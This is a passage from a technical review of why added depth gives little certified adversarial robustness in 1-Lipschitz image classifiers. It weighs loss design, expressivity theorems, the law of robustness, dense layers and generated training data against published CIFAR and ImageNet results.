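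Their theoretical argument rearranges a standard generalization bound to limit how good the margins on the training images can be. If a family of networks is too simple to fit random patterns, those margins cannot be much better than its error on new images allows. They then bound the family's complexity by L times the average length of an image, divided by the desired margin. This bound is too large to show anything. A uniform mid-grey CIFAR image has length 28, so with L = 1 and a margin of 1 the bound is about 28, while the loss in the theorem never exceeds 1. The bound also does not depend on depth or width. The case for the new loss therefore has to rest on experiments.

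The logit annealing loss adds one factor to the loss of Prach and Lampert:

loss = −T·(1 − p)^β · log p, with p computed after subtracting an offset ξ from the true score and dividing all scores by T.

The usual settings are T = 0.75, ξ = 2 and β = 5. As p approaches 1, the new factor reduces the image's influence on training toward zero. Under certificate regularization, the earlier method of rewarding margins, that influence grows without limit. On CIFAR-100, cross-entropy gave a median certified radius of 0.258. Certificate regularization raised the median to 0.275 but increased the variance of the radii by 37%. Logit annealing raised the median to 0.284 and increased the variance by only 9%.

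It is less clear that the annealing is responsible. With nine rival classes that have equal scores and the usual settings, the annealing factor is still 0.92 at a margin of 0.6, so it barely reduces the image's loss. With a single close rival, the factor is 0.49. As β varied from 1 to 7 in a 10-layer LipConvnet on CIFAR-100, certified accuracy stayed between 35.5% and 35.7% at radius 36/255 and fell from 17.2% to 16.1% at 108/255. Lai and colleagues did not try β = 0, which would have given the loss of Prach and Lampert. Most of the benefit could therefore come from the offset and temperature.

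As a package, the loss does work. This table shows the change when Lai and colleagues added it to LiResNet, which they trained partly on generated images:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −0.3 | 0.0 | +0.9 | +1.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | +0.1 | +0.5 | +0.6 | +1.1 |
| ImageNet | +0.1 | +1.0 | +1.6 | +1.7 |

The gains at 36/255 again grow with the number of classes, and on ImageNet every figure improves. So a better loss can do more than trade accuracy at one radius for accuracy at another, though on CIFAR-10 that is sometimes all it does. When Lai and colleagues trained BRONet-M, the smaller of their two CIFAR networks, with this loss and without generated data, certified accuracy rose by 0.8 points at 36/255 and fell by 2.0 at 108/255. They acknowledge that the results at large radii are less consistent.

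### The link to depth

The loss could hide the value of depth. If training mostly rewards the average margin, a fairly simple function may already achieve most of the possible margin, so additional layers would add little. They would help more under a loss that concentrates on difficult images. This is an inference, and the experiments give it little support.

Lai and colleagues trained LipConvnets of four depths and three widths with logit annealing and their own orthogonal layer, BRO. These are the certified accuracies on CIFAR-100 at 36/255, by the number of channels at the start of the network:

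| Layers | 32 channels | 48 channels | 64 channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.1% | 35.8% | 36.2% |
| 10 | 35.4% | 36.2% | 36.7% |
| 15 | 35.5% | 36.5% | 36.6% |
| 20 | 35.7% | 36.1% | 36.5% |

Quadrupling the number of layers added 0.3 to 0.6 points, while doubling the number of channels added 0.8 to 1.3. On Tiny-ImageNet, the 20-layer networks beat the 5-layer ones only at 48 channels, by 0.1 points. Added depth therefore still helped little with the new loss. It is unknown whether the loss changed the effect of depth at all, because Lai and colleagues used only this loss in the depth series. They compared losses across widths, but only at 10 layers, and the advantage of logit annealing over certificate regularization showed no clear trend as width increased.

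The depth experiments of Hu and colleagues have the same limitation, since they all use EMMA. The LipConvnet experiments of Singla and colleagues come closer to testing this explanation. The series with certificate regularization lost less accuracy at great depth, but it also used a new activation, so the loss may explain only part of the difference.

The LiResNet results count against this explanation. Lipschitz regularization does not hold the network's Lipschitz constant at 1, so the network can multiply its scores by 10, which raises its Lipschitz bound tenfold and leaves its certificates unchanged. In effect, it can learn its own temperature, yet going from 6 to 36 blocks added only 1.4 points on CIFAR-10.

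Béthune and colleagues warn that a single training run with fixed loss settings cannot properly compare two designs. They recommend varying the temperature and comparing each design's whole curve of accuracy against robustness. When they did this for networks of different widths on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, the wider networks had better curves, with higher accuracy and larger average margins. A deeper network might also have a better curve than a shallower one but tie with it in a published table that reports only one radius and temperature.

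## Fourth explanation: the networks cannot express or hold enough

Depth might also add little certified accuracy because 1-Lipschitz networks cannot represent good enough classifiers. The architecture may rule out some 1-Lipschitz functions at any size, in which case no number of blocks would help. Or it may be able to represent the right functions, but only with far more parameters than the networks have. In that case, larger networks should do better, provided that training can use the added parameters.

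### The constraint rules out no decision boundary

Béthune and colleagues point out that the Lipschitz constraint cannot lower the best possible clean accuracy, because dividing an ordinary network's scores by its Lipschitz constant makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing its predictions. With a loss tuned for accuracy, they trained a small 1-Lipschitz convolutional network to 88.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 81.0% for LiResNet.

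This rescaling does not enlarge the certificates. Béthune and colleagues use the signed distance function to find the largest possible ones. With two classes, its value at an image is the distance to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. This function is 1-Lipschitz for any boundary. If two images lie on the same side, their distances to the boundary differ by at most the distance between the images. If they lie on opposite sides, the line between them crosses the boundary, so their distances to the boundary add up to at most the length of the line. The certified radius equals the distance to the boundary, so no classifier with the same boundary can have larger certificates.

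The decision boundary of a 1-Lipschitz network can be very irregular. Béthune and colleagues trained one to approximate the signed distance to the fourth iteration of the Koch snowflake, a fractal curve. *1-Lipschitz Neural Distance Fields* uses SLL networks to approximate signed distances to curves and surfaces. However, these problems have only two or three dimensions, while a CIFAR image has 3,072.

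The argument extends to more than two classes. Each class's score can be the signed distance to the edge of the region where the classifier predicts that class, positive inside the region. An image at distance r from the edge of its region then has a score of r for its own class and −r or less for every other, a lead of at least 2r. Each score is 1-Lipschitz, so the lead shrinks by at most twice the distance moved, and the certified radius is r. So for any classifier, some set of 1-Lipschitz scores makes the same predictions and certifies each image's full distance to the edge of its region. Béthune and colleagues prove a multiclass result with slightly different scores.

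### What the networks can approximate

A network still has to compute such a function, at least approximately. The main tool for proving that it can is the restricted Stone–Weierstrass theorem of Anil and colleagues. It applies to a family of 1-Lipschitz functions on a closed and bounded set, under two conditions. The family must contain the maximum and the minimum of any two of its members. And for any two points, it must contain a function that takes any two chosen values there, as long as the values differ by no more than the distance between the points. Such a family can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function f to within any error ε:

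1. For each pair of points x and y, pick a member that agrees with f at both.
2. Hold x fixed. Each of these members is above f − ε near its own y, and finitely many such neighbourhoods cover the whole set. The maximum of those members is above f − ε everywhere and still agrees with f at x.
3. Do this for every x. Each maximum is below f + ε near its own x, and again finitely many neighbourhoods cover the set. The minimum of those maxima is within ε of f everywhere.

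Anil and colleagues meet the first condition by putting two networks side by side and sorting their outputs with a final MinMax. MinMax networks meet the second condition with a single linear layer.

The proof constrains the weights differently from the networks in this report. For ℓ2 distances, each row of the first matrix has length at most 1, and in every later matrix the absolute values in each row add up to at most 1. Certified networks limit the spectral norm instead, and the side-by-side construction then fails because feeding x to two networks at once means computing (x, x), which is √2 times as long as x. Anil and colleagues left open whether MinMax networks with bounded spectral norms can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function, though they had found none that such networks failed to approximate in practice. Brau and colleagues still describe the transfer to the ℓ2 setting as "not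 immediate".

The proof also sets no limit on the number of sorting layers. *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* (2019) contrasts this with the classical theorem for unconstrained networks, which needs only two layers. At the time, nobody had proved that a fixed depth is enough under a Lipschitz constraint.

For residual networks, the answer came from Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*. They study networks of CPL blocks with ReLU. A block with a single neuron and weights (−1, 1)/√2 turns a pair (f, g) into

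(f + ReLU(g − f), g − ReLU(g − f)) = (max(f, g), min(f, g)),

so a ReLU residual block can do the work of MinMax. Any continuous piecewise linear function is a maximum of minimums of linear functions (with constant terms). A network can therefore compute all the linear functions in its first layer and then compare them pair by pair. In this way, Murari and colleagues show that these networks can represent every piecewise linear 1-Lipschitz function exactly, and so approximate every scalar 1-Lipschitz function.

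The theorem requires the network as a whole to be 1-Lipschitz but does not limit the norm of the first layer. If that layer computes k linear functions with slope 1 and similar directions, its norm can be as high as √k. Actual CPL networks hold the layer to norm 1, and Murari and colleagues say that their theory does not show whether those networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function.

Their second theorem removes this problem and fixes the width at d + 3 for inputs of dimension d, or 3,075 for a CIFAR image. In the proof, d channels carry a copy of the image through the network and the other three hold intermediate results, so the network can compute one linear function at a time and compare it with the current result. Computing the maximum of n linear functions takes n − 1 blocks, so 120 blocks could compare 121 functions. All the expressive power in this construction comes from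 depth, but the construction depends on extra linear maps between the blocks, which CPL and SLL networks do not have.

Both theorems cover only functions with a single output, and Brau and colleagues report that the case of several outputs is still unsolved. One network per class could still approximate the signed distances described above, so this gap hardly affects whether good classifiers exist. It matters more for real classifiers, in which all classes share the same layers.

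Network size is the more serious limit. A 1-Lipschitz function on the cube of possible images can take the value ½ or −½ at each corner independently, since the corners are at least 1 apart. To approximate every such function with an error below ½, a network must be able to reproduce every combination of these values. With 3,072 dimensions, the cube has 2³⁰⁷² corners, a number with 925 digits. *Approximation and estimation with Lipschitz-constrained GroupSort2 networks* (2026) derives approximation rates for MinMax networks, but no rate that covers all 1-Lipschitz functions can be useful in so many dimensions. Recognizing objects presumably takes a much simpler function than the worst case. The theorems make it unlikely that the architecture is a hard barrier, but they do not establish how large a network has to be or whether training would find the right weights.

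### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, address size directly. Suppose that a model with p parameters fits n training points in d dimensions, and that the labels contain some noise. If the model fits the labels more closely than the noise level, its Lipschitz constant must be at least of order

√(nd/p),

ignoring logarithmic factors. A constant of order 1 therefore takes about nd parameters, whereas fitting the points without any smoothness takes only about n. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, nd is 154 million. That is about three times the size of the 12-block LiResNet with 512 channels, but less than the size of the XL versions of CPL and SLL.

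The proof uses isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions, such as the uniform distribution on a sphere. Under isoperimetry, a function with a small Lipschitz constant L is close to its average value at almost every point. Such a function rarely matches a random label of 1 or −1, and the chance that it matches n of them is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, so p must be at least about nd/L² for one of them to fit the data. This bound is nearly the best possible, because a sum of smooth bumps, one at each training point, fits the data with n(d + 1) parameters.

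Besides isoperimetry and noisy labels, the theorem assumes squared error and weights that are not extremely large. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports that later work extended such laws to common classification losses. The isoperimetry assumption matters more. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) allows any distribution on a bounded set and proves a weaker lower bound of √(n/p). Under this bound, a Lipschitz constant of order 1 requires only about n parameters, so the factor of 3,072 depends on the geometry of the data. The paper also proves that any function that fits the noisy data, whatever its size, has a Lipschitz constant of at least order n^(1/d), but this is only 1.004 for CIFAR-10 and so rules out nothing.

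Images also vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. Bubeck and Sellke hope that d can be replaced by a smaller effective dimension, but estimates of it differ widely. For ImageNet, they guess that the effective dimension is about a hundredth of the number of pixel values, which leads them to suggest 10 to 100 billion parameters. They also cite an estimate of about 40 dimensions, which would give only 0.6 billion parameters. They call this discussion "highly speculative".

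The figure of 154 million parameters is even less relevant at the scale of the usual perturbations. For points spread uniformly over the cube of possible CIFAR images, the theorem's unit of distance is the cube's diagonal, which is 55. Two random points in this cube are about 23 apart, and a Lipschitz constant of order 1 would mean certified radii of a similar order. But the usual certified radius is only 36/255, or 0.14. With labels of 1 and −1, this radius allows a slope of 7.1, or 393 per diagonal. With L = 393, nd/L² is about 1,000 parameters. Real images are not uniformly distributed, so 1,000 is no more reliable than 154 million. But the law is no reason to expect certification at 36/255 to take hundreds of millions of parameters.

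The random-label experiment of Béthune and colleagues in the previous section comes close to testing this explanation directly. The labels were pure noise, and the second network fitted nearly all of them while certifying most of the images at 36/255. It had two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, or about 4.3 million parameters, which is a thirty-sixth of nd. It certified only 19% of the images at 72/255, but it was trained with a loss that targeted a margin of just 36/255.

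The law also applies only partly to many certified networks, because they do not fit their training data below the noise level. A network that misclassifies many training images can be very smooth with few parameters. In the extreme case, a constant function has a Lipschitz constant of zero. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training at the noise level would avoid the law's conclusion. The law becomes relevant again if the aim is to fit the remaining difficult images without losing smoothness. Even then, it concerns only the number of parameters, so it does not favour depth over width.

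### Rounded surfaces from flat pieces

Leino's result on piecewise linear networks, described earlier, gives a different reason why certification takes capacity. A ReLU or MinMax network needs extra flat pieces to approximate the rounded surface, part of a sphere, at distance ε from a corner of the decision boundary. It needs these pieces only for the certificate, since they don't change any prediction on clean images.

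The number of pieces grows quickly with dimension. Suppose d perpendicular flat pieces of the boundary meet at a corner, and the certificate should reach ε at every point at least 1.05ε from the corner. A flat piece that touches the sphere stays within this limit only up to 18° from the point of contact. Three pieces are enough in two dimensions, but ten dimensions take at least 86 and twenty take at least 12,000. These lower bounds come from comparing the area that one piece can cover with the area of the rounded surface.

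Depth should be an efficient way to produce corners where many flat pieces meet. Anil and colleagues explain that a MinMax layer can fold space, so that whatever the later layers compute appears on both sides of the fold. In the plane, each additional fold through a corner can double the number of flat pieces around it, so ten folds can give 1,024. MinMax networks in their cone-fitting experiment came much closer to the cone at depth 7 than at depth 3, which is consistent with this. Adding convolutional blocks to image classifiers did not have a comparable effect, so either such corners are not what the classifiers lack or training does not place the folds where they would help.

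### Dense layers helped where convolutional blocks had not

Hu, Leino and colleagues (2024) ran the best experiment on capacity. They started with a LiResNet with 12 blocks and 512 channels, trained partly on generated images, and tried several ways to enlarge it. One was the spatial MLP, a linear residual block that mixes all positions of the feature grid, somewhat like attention but with fixed weights. Another was to add dense (fully connected) layers just before the classification head. The table gives certified accuracy at 36/255.

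| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, 12 blocks, 512 channels | 70.0% | 41.5% |
| with 8 spatial MLP blocks after the convolutions | 70.2% | 41.2% |
| with a spatial MLP block after every convolution | 70.3% | 41.7% |
| with 8 dense layers | 73.4% | 43.6% |
| with 16 dense layers | 73.7% | 44.0% |
| with 8 dense layers and an orthogonal neck | 74.5% | 44.9% |
| with 8 orthogonal residual dense layers and an orthogonal neck | 75.6% | 46.5% |

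Eight dense layers added 3.4 points on CIFAR-10, whereas going from 12 to 36 convolutional blocks added 0.6 in the earlier experiments with 256 channels. Dense layers also have diminishing returns, since the next eight added only 0.3.

The last two rows change how the network controls its Lipschitz constant. Hu, Leino and colleagues made the neck orthogonal, which added 1.1 points, and then replaced the eight dense layers with Cholesky-orthogonalized residual dense (CHORD) layers, which added another 1.1. Any invertible square matrix V can be made orthogonal in two steps:

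1. Find the lower triangular matrix L with LLᵀ = VVᵀ. This is the Cholesky decomposition.
2. Solve LW = V for W.

The result is orthogonal because WWᵀ = L⁻¹(VVᵀ)(L⁻¹)ᵀ = I. For example, if V has rows (3, 4) and (0, 5), then VVᵀ has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25), and L has rows (5, 0) and (4, 3). The first row of W is (3, 4)/5 = (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting 4 times this row from (0, 5) and dividing by 3 gives the second row, (−0.8, 0.6). These are the steps of the Gram–Schmidt process, but the Cholesky version is less sensitive to rounding errors. The near-identity layers described earlier, called CHORD layers, apply the Cholesky method to I + V.

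The Cholesky step typically takes half as long as the Cayley transform. Training a whole network for one epoch took 32.4 seconds with CHORD layers, 37.8 with Cayley layers and 51.2 with the matrix exponential. Hu, Leino and colleagues kept ordinary Lipschitz regularization for the convolutions, because making them orthogonal would require moving the feature maps to the frequency domain and back.

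The type of dense layer mattered too. The earlier comparison of dense layers, which used better generated data, also included two types that are not exactly orthogonal, AOL and SLL. On CIFAR-10, AOL layers reached 75.4% and SLL layers, with corrected code, reached 75.6%, compared with 77.0% for ordinary dense layers with regularization. So the SLL layers, which are ReLU residual blocks of the kind the approximation theorem supports, did worse here than plain linear layers with MinMax.

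### Why dense layers?

Hu, Leino and colleagues say that dense layers add millions of parameters but little computation, and that the Lipschitz constraint keeps those parameters from causing much overfitting. A dense layer with 2,048 neurons, the size in their final network, has 4.2 million weights and uses each of them once per image. A convolutional block with 512 channels has 2.4 million weights and uses each of them at all 256 grid positions. The eight dense layers together have 14 times as many weights as one convolutional block but need only about an eighteenth of the multiplications.

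But the number of weights cannot be the whole reason. Spatial MLPs with separate weights for 32 groups of channels have 2.1 million weights per block, nearly as many as a convolutional block, and Hu, Leino and colleagues saw no great difference between group counts from 2 to 32. The dense layers' ability to combine information from the whole image cannot be the reason either, since spatial MLPs also do this.

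A more likely reason is that dense layers do not share weights. A convolution applies the same weights at every position, and a spatial MLP applies the same weights to all the channels in a group. A dense layer can respond to any combination of features, which should make it easier to fit individual difficult images. Béthune and colleagues' random-label network, which had only dense layers, shows that such layers can do this under a Lipschitz constraint. The lack of weight sharing would also help explain why the CPL and SLL networks did fairly well with so few weights in their convolutions. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, for instance by giving the convolutional part position-specific weights.

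The result also weakens the argument that slack between layers makes deep networks useless. The first eight dense layers used regularization, which did not force them to be orthogonal, and they added eight factors to the product of bounds. Sixteen layers added sixteen factors, and certified accuracy rose both times. The later gain from orthogonal layers suggests that slack may still have reduced certified accuracy, but by less than the additional layers raised it.

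Strictly speaking, this was a gain from depth, because the dense layers come one after another, but this report counts only the blocks in the main body as depth. Hu, Leino and colleagues did not compare eight dense layers with one or two much wider ones, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the dense part's depth from that of its width.

### Do the networks underfit?

The case for more capacity rests on the claim by Hu, Leino and colleagues that LiResNet cannot overfit even the CIFAR-10 training set. They add that such networks use much of their capacity on outliers or images very close to the decision boundary. The gain from dense layers supports their claim, since 34 million more weights would be unlikely to improve test results so much if the network already overfitted. Comparing certified accuracy on training and test images would give the most direct evidence, but their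 tables list only test results.

However, failing to fit the training set does not prove that a network is too small, because a large network can also underfit when its training task is harder. The random-label network had less than a tenth of LiResNet's parameters and fitted nearly all its images, but its task was easier in two respects. Béthune and colleagues used no data augmentation, so they trained it on the same 50,000 images in every epoch, whereas augmentation alters the images each time. They also trained for a margin of 36/255, while Hu, Leino and colleagues trained their final network for a radius of 108/255.

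Limited capacity alone also does not explain why a better supply of generated images added another 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 with no change to the network.

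## Fifth explanation: too little training data

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have only 50,000 training images. A certified network of moderate size may already have learned everything about robustness that it can learn from so few images. More blocks or channels would then only help it memorize the training images, so certified accuracy would rise on those images but not on the test images. This is nearly the opposite of the capacity explanation, under which the networks are too small to fit even the images they have.

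This explanation can be tested by training on more images, which several teams have done using generated images. Certified accuracies in this section are at a radius of 36/255 unless stated otherwise.

### Making a million more images

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To produce a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Hu and colleagues trained a diffusion model on the training images and class labels of each dataset, so they could generate images of a chosen class, such as trucks or horses, and label them accordingly. They generated 1 million images per dataset and put 256 real and 256 generated images in every training batch. They applied RandAugment, a strong augmentation that distorts images at random, only to the real images.

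The table shows the effect on LiResNet with 12 blocks and 512 channels, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset | Real images only | With generated images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 66.9% (81.3%) | 70.1% (82.1%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 38.3% (55.2%) | 41.5% (55.5%) |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 30.6% (44.6%) | 33.6% (46.7%) |

Certified accuracy rose by at least 3 points on every dataset, whereas going from 6 to 36 blocks had added at most 1.4 points. The network had no more parameters than before. But its batches were twice as large, so it probably processed twice as many images during training, which could explain some of the gain.

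### Generator, filter and mix

Hu, Leino and colleagues studied the method in more detail with their larger network, which adds eight orthogonal dense layers to LiResNet. They compared IDDPM, the diffusion model that Hu and colleagues had used, with a newer one, EDM. On CIFAR-10, IDDPM has a Fréchet inception distance of 3.27 and EDM has one of 1.79. This distance measures how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones, so lower is better.

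They also tried a filter. A separate, non-robust classifier scored each generated image by the probability it gave to the requested class, and they dropped the lowest 20%. These are all the certified accuracies they report:

| Generator | Filter | Real : generated | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 1 : 0 | 69.2% | 39.0% |
| IDDPM | no | 1 : 1 | 75.6% | 46.5% |
| IDDPM | yes | 1 : 1 | 75.9% | 47.6% |
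| EDM | no | 1 : 1 | 76.1% | 47.3% |
| EDM | yes | 1 : 1 | 76.5% | 48.5% |
| EDM | yes | 1 : 2 | 77.1% | 49.2% |
| EDM | yes | 1 : 3 | 78.1% | 50.1% |
| EDM | yes | 0 : 1 | 75.4% | 47.6% |

Most of the benefit comes from using generated images at all. Unfiltered images from the older generator added 6.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.5 on CIFAR-100. The better generator added another 0.5 to 0.9 points. Filtering added 0.3 or 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 but more than 1 on CIFAR-100, where Hu, Leino and colleagues report that a larger share of the generated images does not match the requested class.

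Raising the number of generated images per real image from one to three added 1.6 points on both datasets. In the final setting, each batch had 256 real and 768 generated images. If an epoch still meant one pass through the real images, a network trained this way processed four times as many images as one trained on real data alone. The table therefore does not separate the effect of the mix from the effect of longer training.

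Generated images also help on ImageNet, which already has about 1.3 million real training images. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson list BRONet, the network of Lai and colleagues, at 37.6% certified accuracy when trained on real images only and 40.7% when generated images are added.

### Does "no external data" still hold?

Hu and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they had used no external data. That was accurate, because they trained their diffusion models only on each dataset's training set and used no filter.

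The 2024 filter was a ResNeXt-101 network pretrained on 940 million outside images, and Hu, Leino and colleagues trained only its last layer on the dataset in question. The outside images therefore influenced which generated images the certified network trained on. "No external data" is true of the 78.1% and 50.1% results only in the narrow sense that the certified network never trained on an outside image.

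The filter probably matters little for the conclusions. Without it, and so with no outside data, EDM images in equal proportion still gave 76.1% and 47.3%. Hu, Leino and colleagues did not report the 1:3 mix without the filter. If the filter has the same effect there, it accounts for about 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on CIFAR-100. A filter trained only on CIFAR images would remove the doubt. The issue also affects later work, because Hu, Hu and Fredrikson trained their CIFAR networks on the same generated images.

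### Do larger networks gain more?

If larger networks gain little because there are too few training images, generated data should help them more than smaller networks. The results for the dense layers fit this prediction well. With real images only, LiResNet with the orthogonal dense layers has a certified accuracy 2.3 points higher than plain LiResNet on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 points higher on CIFAR-100. With IDDPM images in equal proportion, the gaps are 5.5 and 5.0 points. The figures come from two papers that used different training radii, but the radii differ in both comparisons, so they are unlikely to explain why the gaps grow.

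The best evidence on depth is from Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data*. They trained LOT and LiResNet networks of several sizes on CIFAR-10 with between 50,000 and 10 million unfiltered EDM images. They kept each epoch at 50,000 images, of which 70% were generated, so the networks trained with generated data did not process more images than the others. The table shows certified accuracy after their longest training runs. For networks trained with generated data, it shows the best of the results with 1, 5 and 10 million generated images.

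| Network | Real images only | With generated images |
|---|---|---|
| LOT, 10 layers | 63.8% | 68.1% |
| LOT, 20 layers | 63.6% | 68.7% |
| LOT, 40 layers | 64.4% | 69.1% |
| LiResNet, 6 blocks, 128 channels | 64.1% | 66.6% |
| LiResNet, 12 blocks, 128 channels | 64.8% | 67.1% |
| LiResNet, 18 blocks, 128 channels | 64.9% | 67.6% |
| LiResNet, 18 blocks, 256 channels | 65.2% | 68.1% |

The generated images raised the certified accuracy of every network, by 4 to 5 points for LOT and 2 to 3 for LiResNet, but they barely changed how much depth helped. Going from 10 to 40 LOT layers added 0.6 points without them and 1.0 with them. Going from 6 to 18 LiResNet blocks added 0.7 and 1.0. Altstidl and colleagues trained each network once and warn that a different random seed or a small change in settings can shift certified accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point. In their shorter LiResNet runs, depth added less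 with generated data than without. Doubling the width of LiResNet added 0.2 or 0.3 points more with generated data than without at all three training lengths.

At these sizes, then, a shortage of images seems to have prevented much of the benefit of dense layers, but not of convolutional blocks. Much larger networks may behave differently. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson found that certified accuracy on CIFAR fell when they enlarged their networks further, and they used generated images to counter this.

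Longer training more clearly supports the idea that the networks had learned all they could from 50,000 images. When Altstidl and colleagues trained the 40-layer LOT network for 600 epochs instead of 200, its certified accuracy fell by 0.1 points with real images and rose by 1.5 points with generated ones.

### The plateau at one million

Altstidl and colleagues found almost no further gain beyond 1 million generated images at any network size. The largest LiResNet reached 68.05% certified accuracy with 1 million and 68.11% with 10 million. Over 2,400 epochs, it processed 84 million generated images, counting repeats. Each image therefore appeared about 84 times in the first case and 8 times in the second, and the extra repetition did no measurable harm.

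The plateau makes sense if generated data work by reducing overfitting. Altstidl and colleagues measured the generalization gap, the difference between clean accuracy on training and test images. Generated data mostly closed this gap, and the networks whose gap shrank most also tended to gain the most certified accuracy. They connect this result to Béthune and colleagues' observation that the training loss of a Lipschitz-constrained classifier approaches its test loss as the training set grows. Once the two losses agree, more images cannot reduce overfitting further, and only a better fit can help. The theory does not give the number of images needed to reach this point.

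Another possible reason for the plateau is that the diffusion model learned from the same 50,000 images, so after a certain point the new images it generates may add little new information. Comparing 1 million generated images with 1 million real ones would show which reason matters more, but CIFAR does not have that many real images.

### Five points per doubling

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, avoided the problem by training on random subsets of the real images. When they reduced the dataset by some factor, they multiplied the number of epochs by the same factor to keep the amount of computation constant. On CIFAR-10, each doubling of the dataset added about 5 points of certified accuracy. Increasing computation alone helped much less and soon stopped helping.

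A constant gain per doubling means that certified accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of images. This growth must eventually stop, and the results on three datasets together look like an S-shaped curve. The curve is flat at first on CIFAR-100, where a small training set leaves the network near chance level, and flattens again on MNIST, where certified accuracy approaches 100%.

At 5 points per doubling, the 8.9 points that Hu, Leino and colleagues gained on CIFAR-10 correspond to 1.8 doublings, or about 120,000 additional real images. If their generated images were as useful as real ones, adding a million would have given 4.4 doublings, or a gain of 22 points. This calculation is rough, since their network is different and the curve may flatten above 50,000 images, but it suggests that a generated image helps much less than a real one. Prach and Lampert also trained on subsets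 of a million generated images. The gains continued past 50,000 but eventually shrank for 1-Lipschitz networks of fixed size.

They do not know why the growth is logarithmic, but they suggest that a prediction may depend mainly on the closest training images. If the data has an effective dimension of d*, the typical distance to the nearest training image is proportional to n^(−1/d*), where n is the number of training images. They estimate d* at about 28 for CIFAR-10, so doubling the dataset brings the nearest image only 2.4% closer. Reducing that distance to about 1 would require some 10³¹ images.

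### Why ordinary classifiers need fewer images

The same 50,000 images are enough for an ordinary network to reach about 95% clean accuracy. Prach and Lampert prove that the amounts of data needed for accuracy and for robustness can be extremely far apart. Their example works as follows:

1. Each input has 22 coordinates that are randomly 1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a class to each of the 4.2 million combinations.
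2. A 23rd coordinate has a tiny value, and its sign gives away the class.
3. An ordinary classifier can read the last coordinate and always be right.
4. A small perturbation can erase that coordinate, so a robust classifier has to learn the rule itself. From 50,000 examples it learns the class of at most 1.2% of the combinations and has to guess the rest.

Averaged over all possible rules, no training method can exceed 50.6% robust accuracy here, although a perfectly robust classifier exists for every rule.

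CIFAR-10 has a milder version of this property. Prach and Lampert sorted the 3,072 directions of image space by how much the images vary along them. The last 2,560 directions contain only 2% of the variance. An ordinary network trained on only these directions reached 85% test accuracy, while a 1-Lipschitz network reached only 9% certified accuracy, even on the training set. A robust classifier has to ignore this faint but informative detail and use the large-scale differences between images, which are harder to generalize from.

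### Underfitting or overfitting?

In 2023, Prach and Lampert wrote in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* that fitting the training data is generally harder for 1-Lipschitz networks than generalizing. Hu, Leino and colleagues similarly said that LiResNet could not overfit CIFAR-10.

Later experiments by Prach and Lampert contradict this, showing that 1-Lipschitz networks can overfit badly. With data augmentation, a convolutional network with CPL layers certified 93% of the training images but only 62% of the test images. Without augmentation, a fully connected network with AOL layers certified nearly all the training images even at radius 1, but again did much worse on test images.

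Differences in training probably explain the disagreement, since the same network can underfit or overfit depending on how it is trained. Prach and Lampert usually trained for 3,000 epochs with random crops, flips and blanked-out patches, and they note that robust overfitting takes many epochs. LiResNet was trained for 800 epochs with RandAugment, a stronger form of augmentation. Prach and Lampert also caution that their networks have enough capacity for 50,000 images but may not for a much larger dataset, where they expect larger networks to help.

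### Easier images, or just more of them?

Hu, Leino and colleagues explain the benefit of generated data differently. They think hard images take up much of the network's capacity, and that adding easy ones frees some of it by making the hard ones a smaller part of the training set. Generated images are easier to classify on average, since training accuracy rises faster on them. The researchers also point out that too many generated images can lower the clean accuracy of ordinary networks, which fit hard images easily.

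Another possible explanation for that contrast is that diffusion models reproduce faint detail poorly. Ordinary networks rely partly on this detail, while certified networks cannot use it.

Three results also fit badly with the idea of freed capacity. First, the network with dense layers gained 6.4 points on CIFAR-10 from the older generator's images, twice as much as the smaller LiResNet, although the smallest networks should benefit most from easier images if capacity is scarce. Second, when Altstidl and colleagues held generated images at 70% of each batch, certified accuracy generally improved as the number of different generated images rose to about 1 million. Under the freed-capacity explanation, that number should matter little when the share is fixed. Third, training on generated images alone gave 75.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 78.1% for the best mix, although it should work best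 if easier images free capacity. Hu, Leino and colleagues attribute this drop to overfitting, which is hard to reconcile with the view that their networks underfit.

Overfitting explains all of this more easily. The subset experiments also support it, because the images in a random half of CIFAR-10 are, on average, as difficult as those in the full dataset. But easier images may still help somewhat. The filter helped, and it removes the images that are hardest to recognize, although many of those are mislabeled.

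An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying the number of generated images and their difficulty independently. It would need four sets: 50,000 easy images, 50,000 as hard as the real images, and a million of each kind. Difficulty could be measured by the margins of an already trained certified network. The network being trained, the number of training steps and the share of generated images in each batch would have to be the same for all four sets. The 50,000 easy images should bring most of the gain if easy images free capacity, whereas the million hard images should do so if generated data prevent overfitting. Certified accuracy on the real training images would provide a second check, because freed capacity should raise it and less overfitting should lower it.

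## Depth against width at one to two billion parameters

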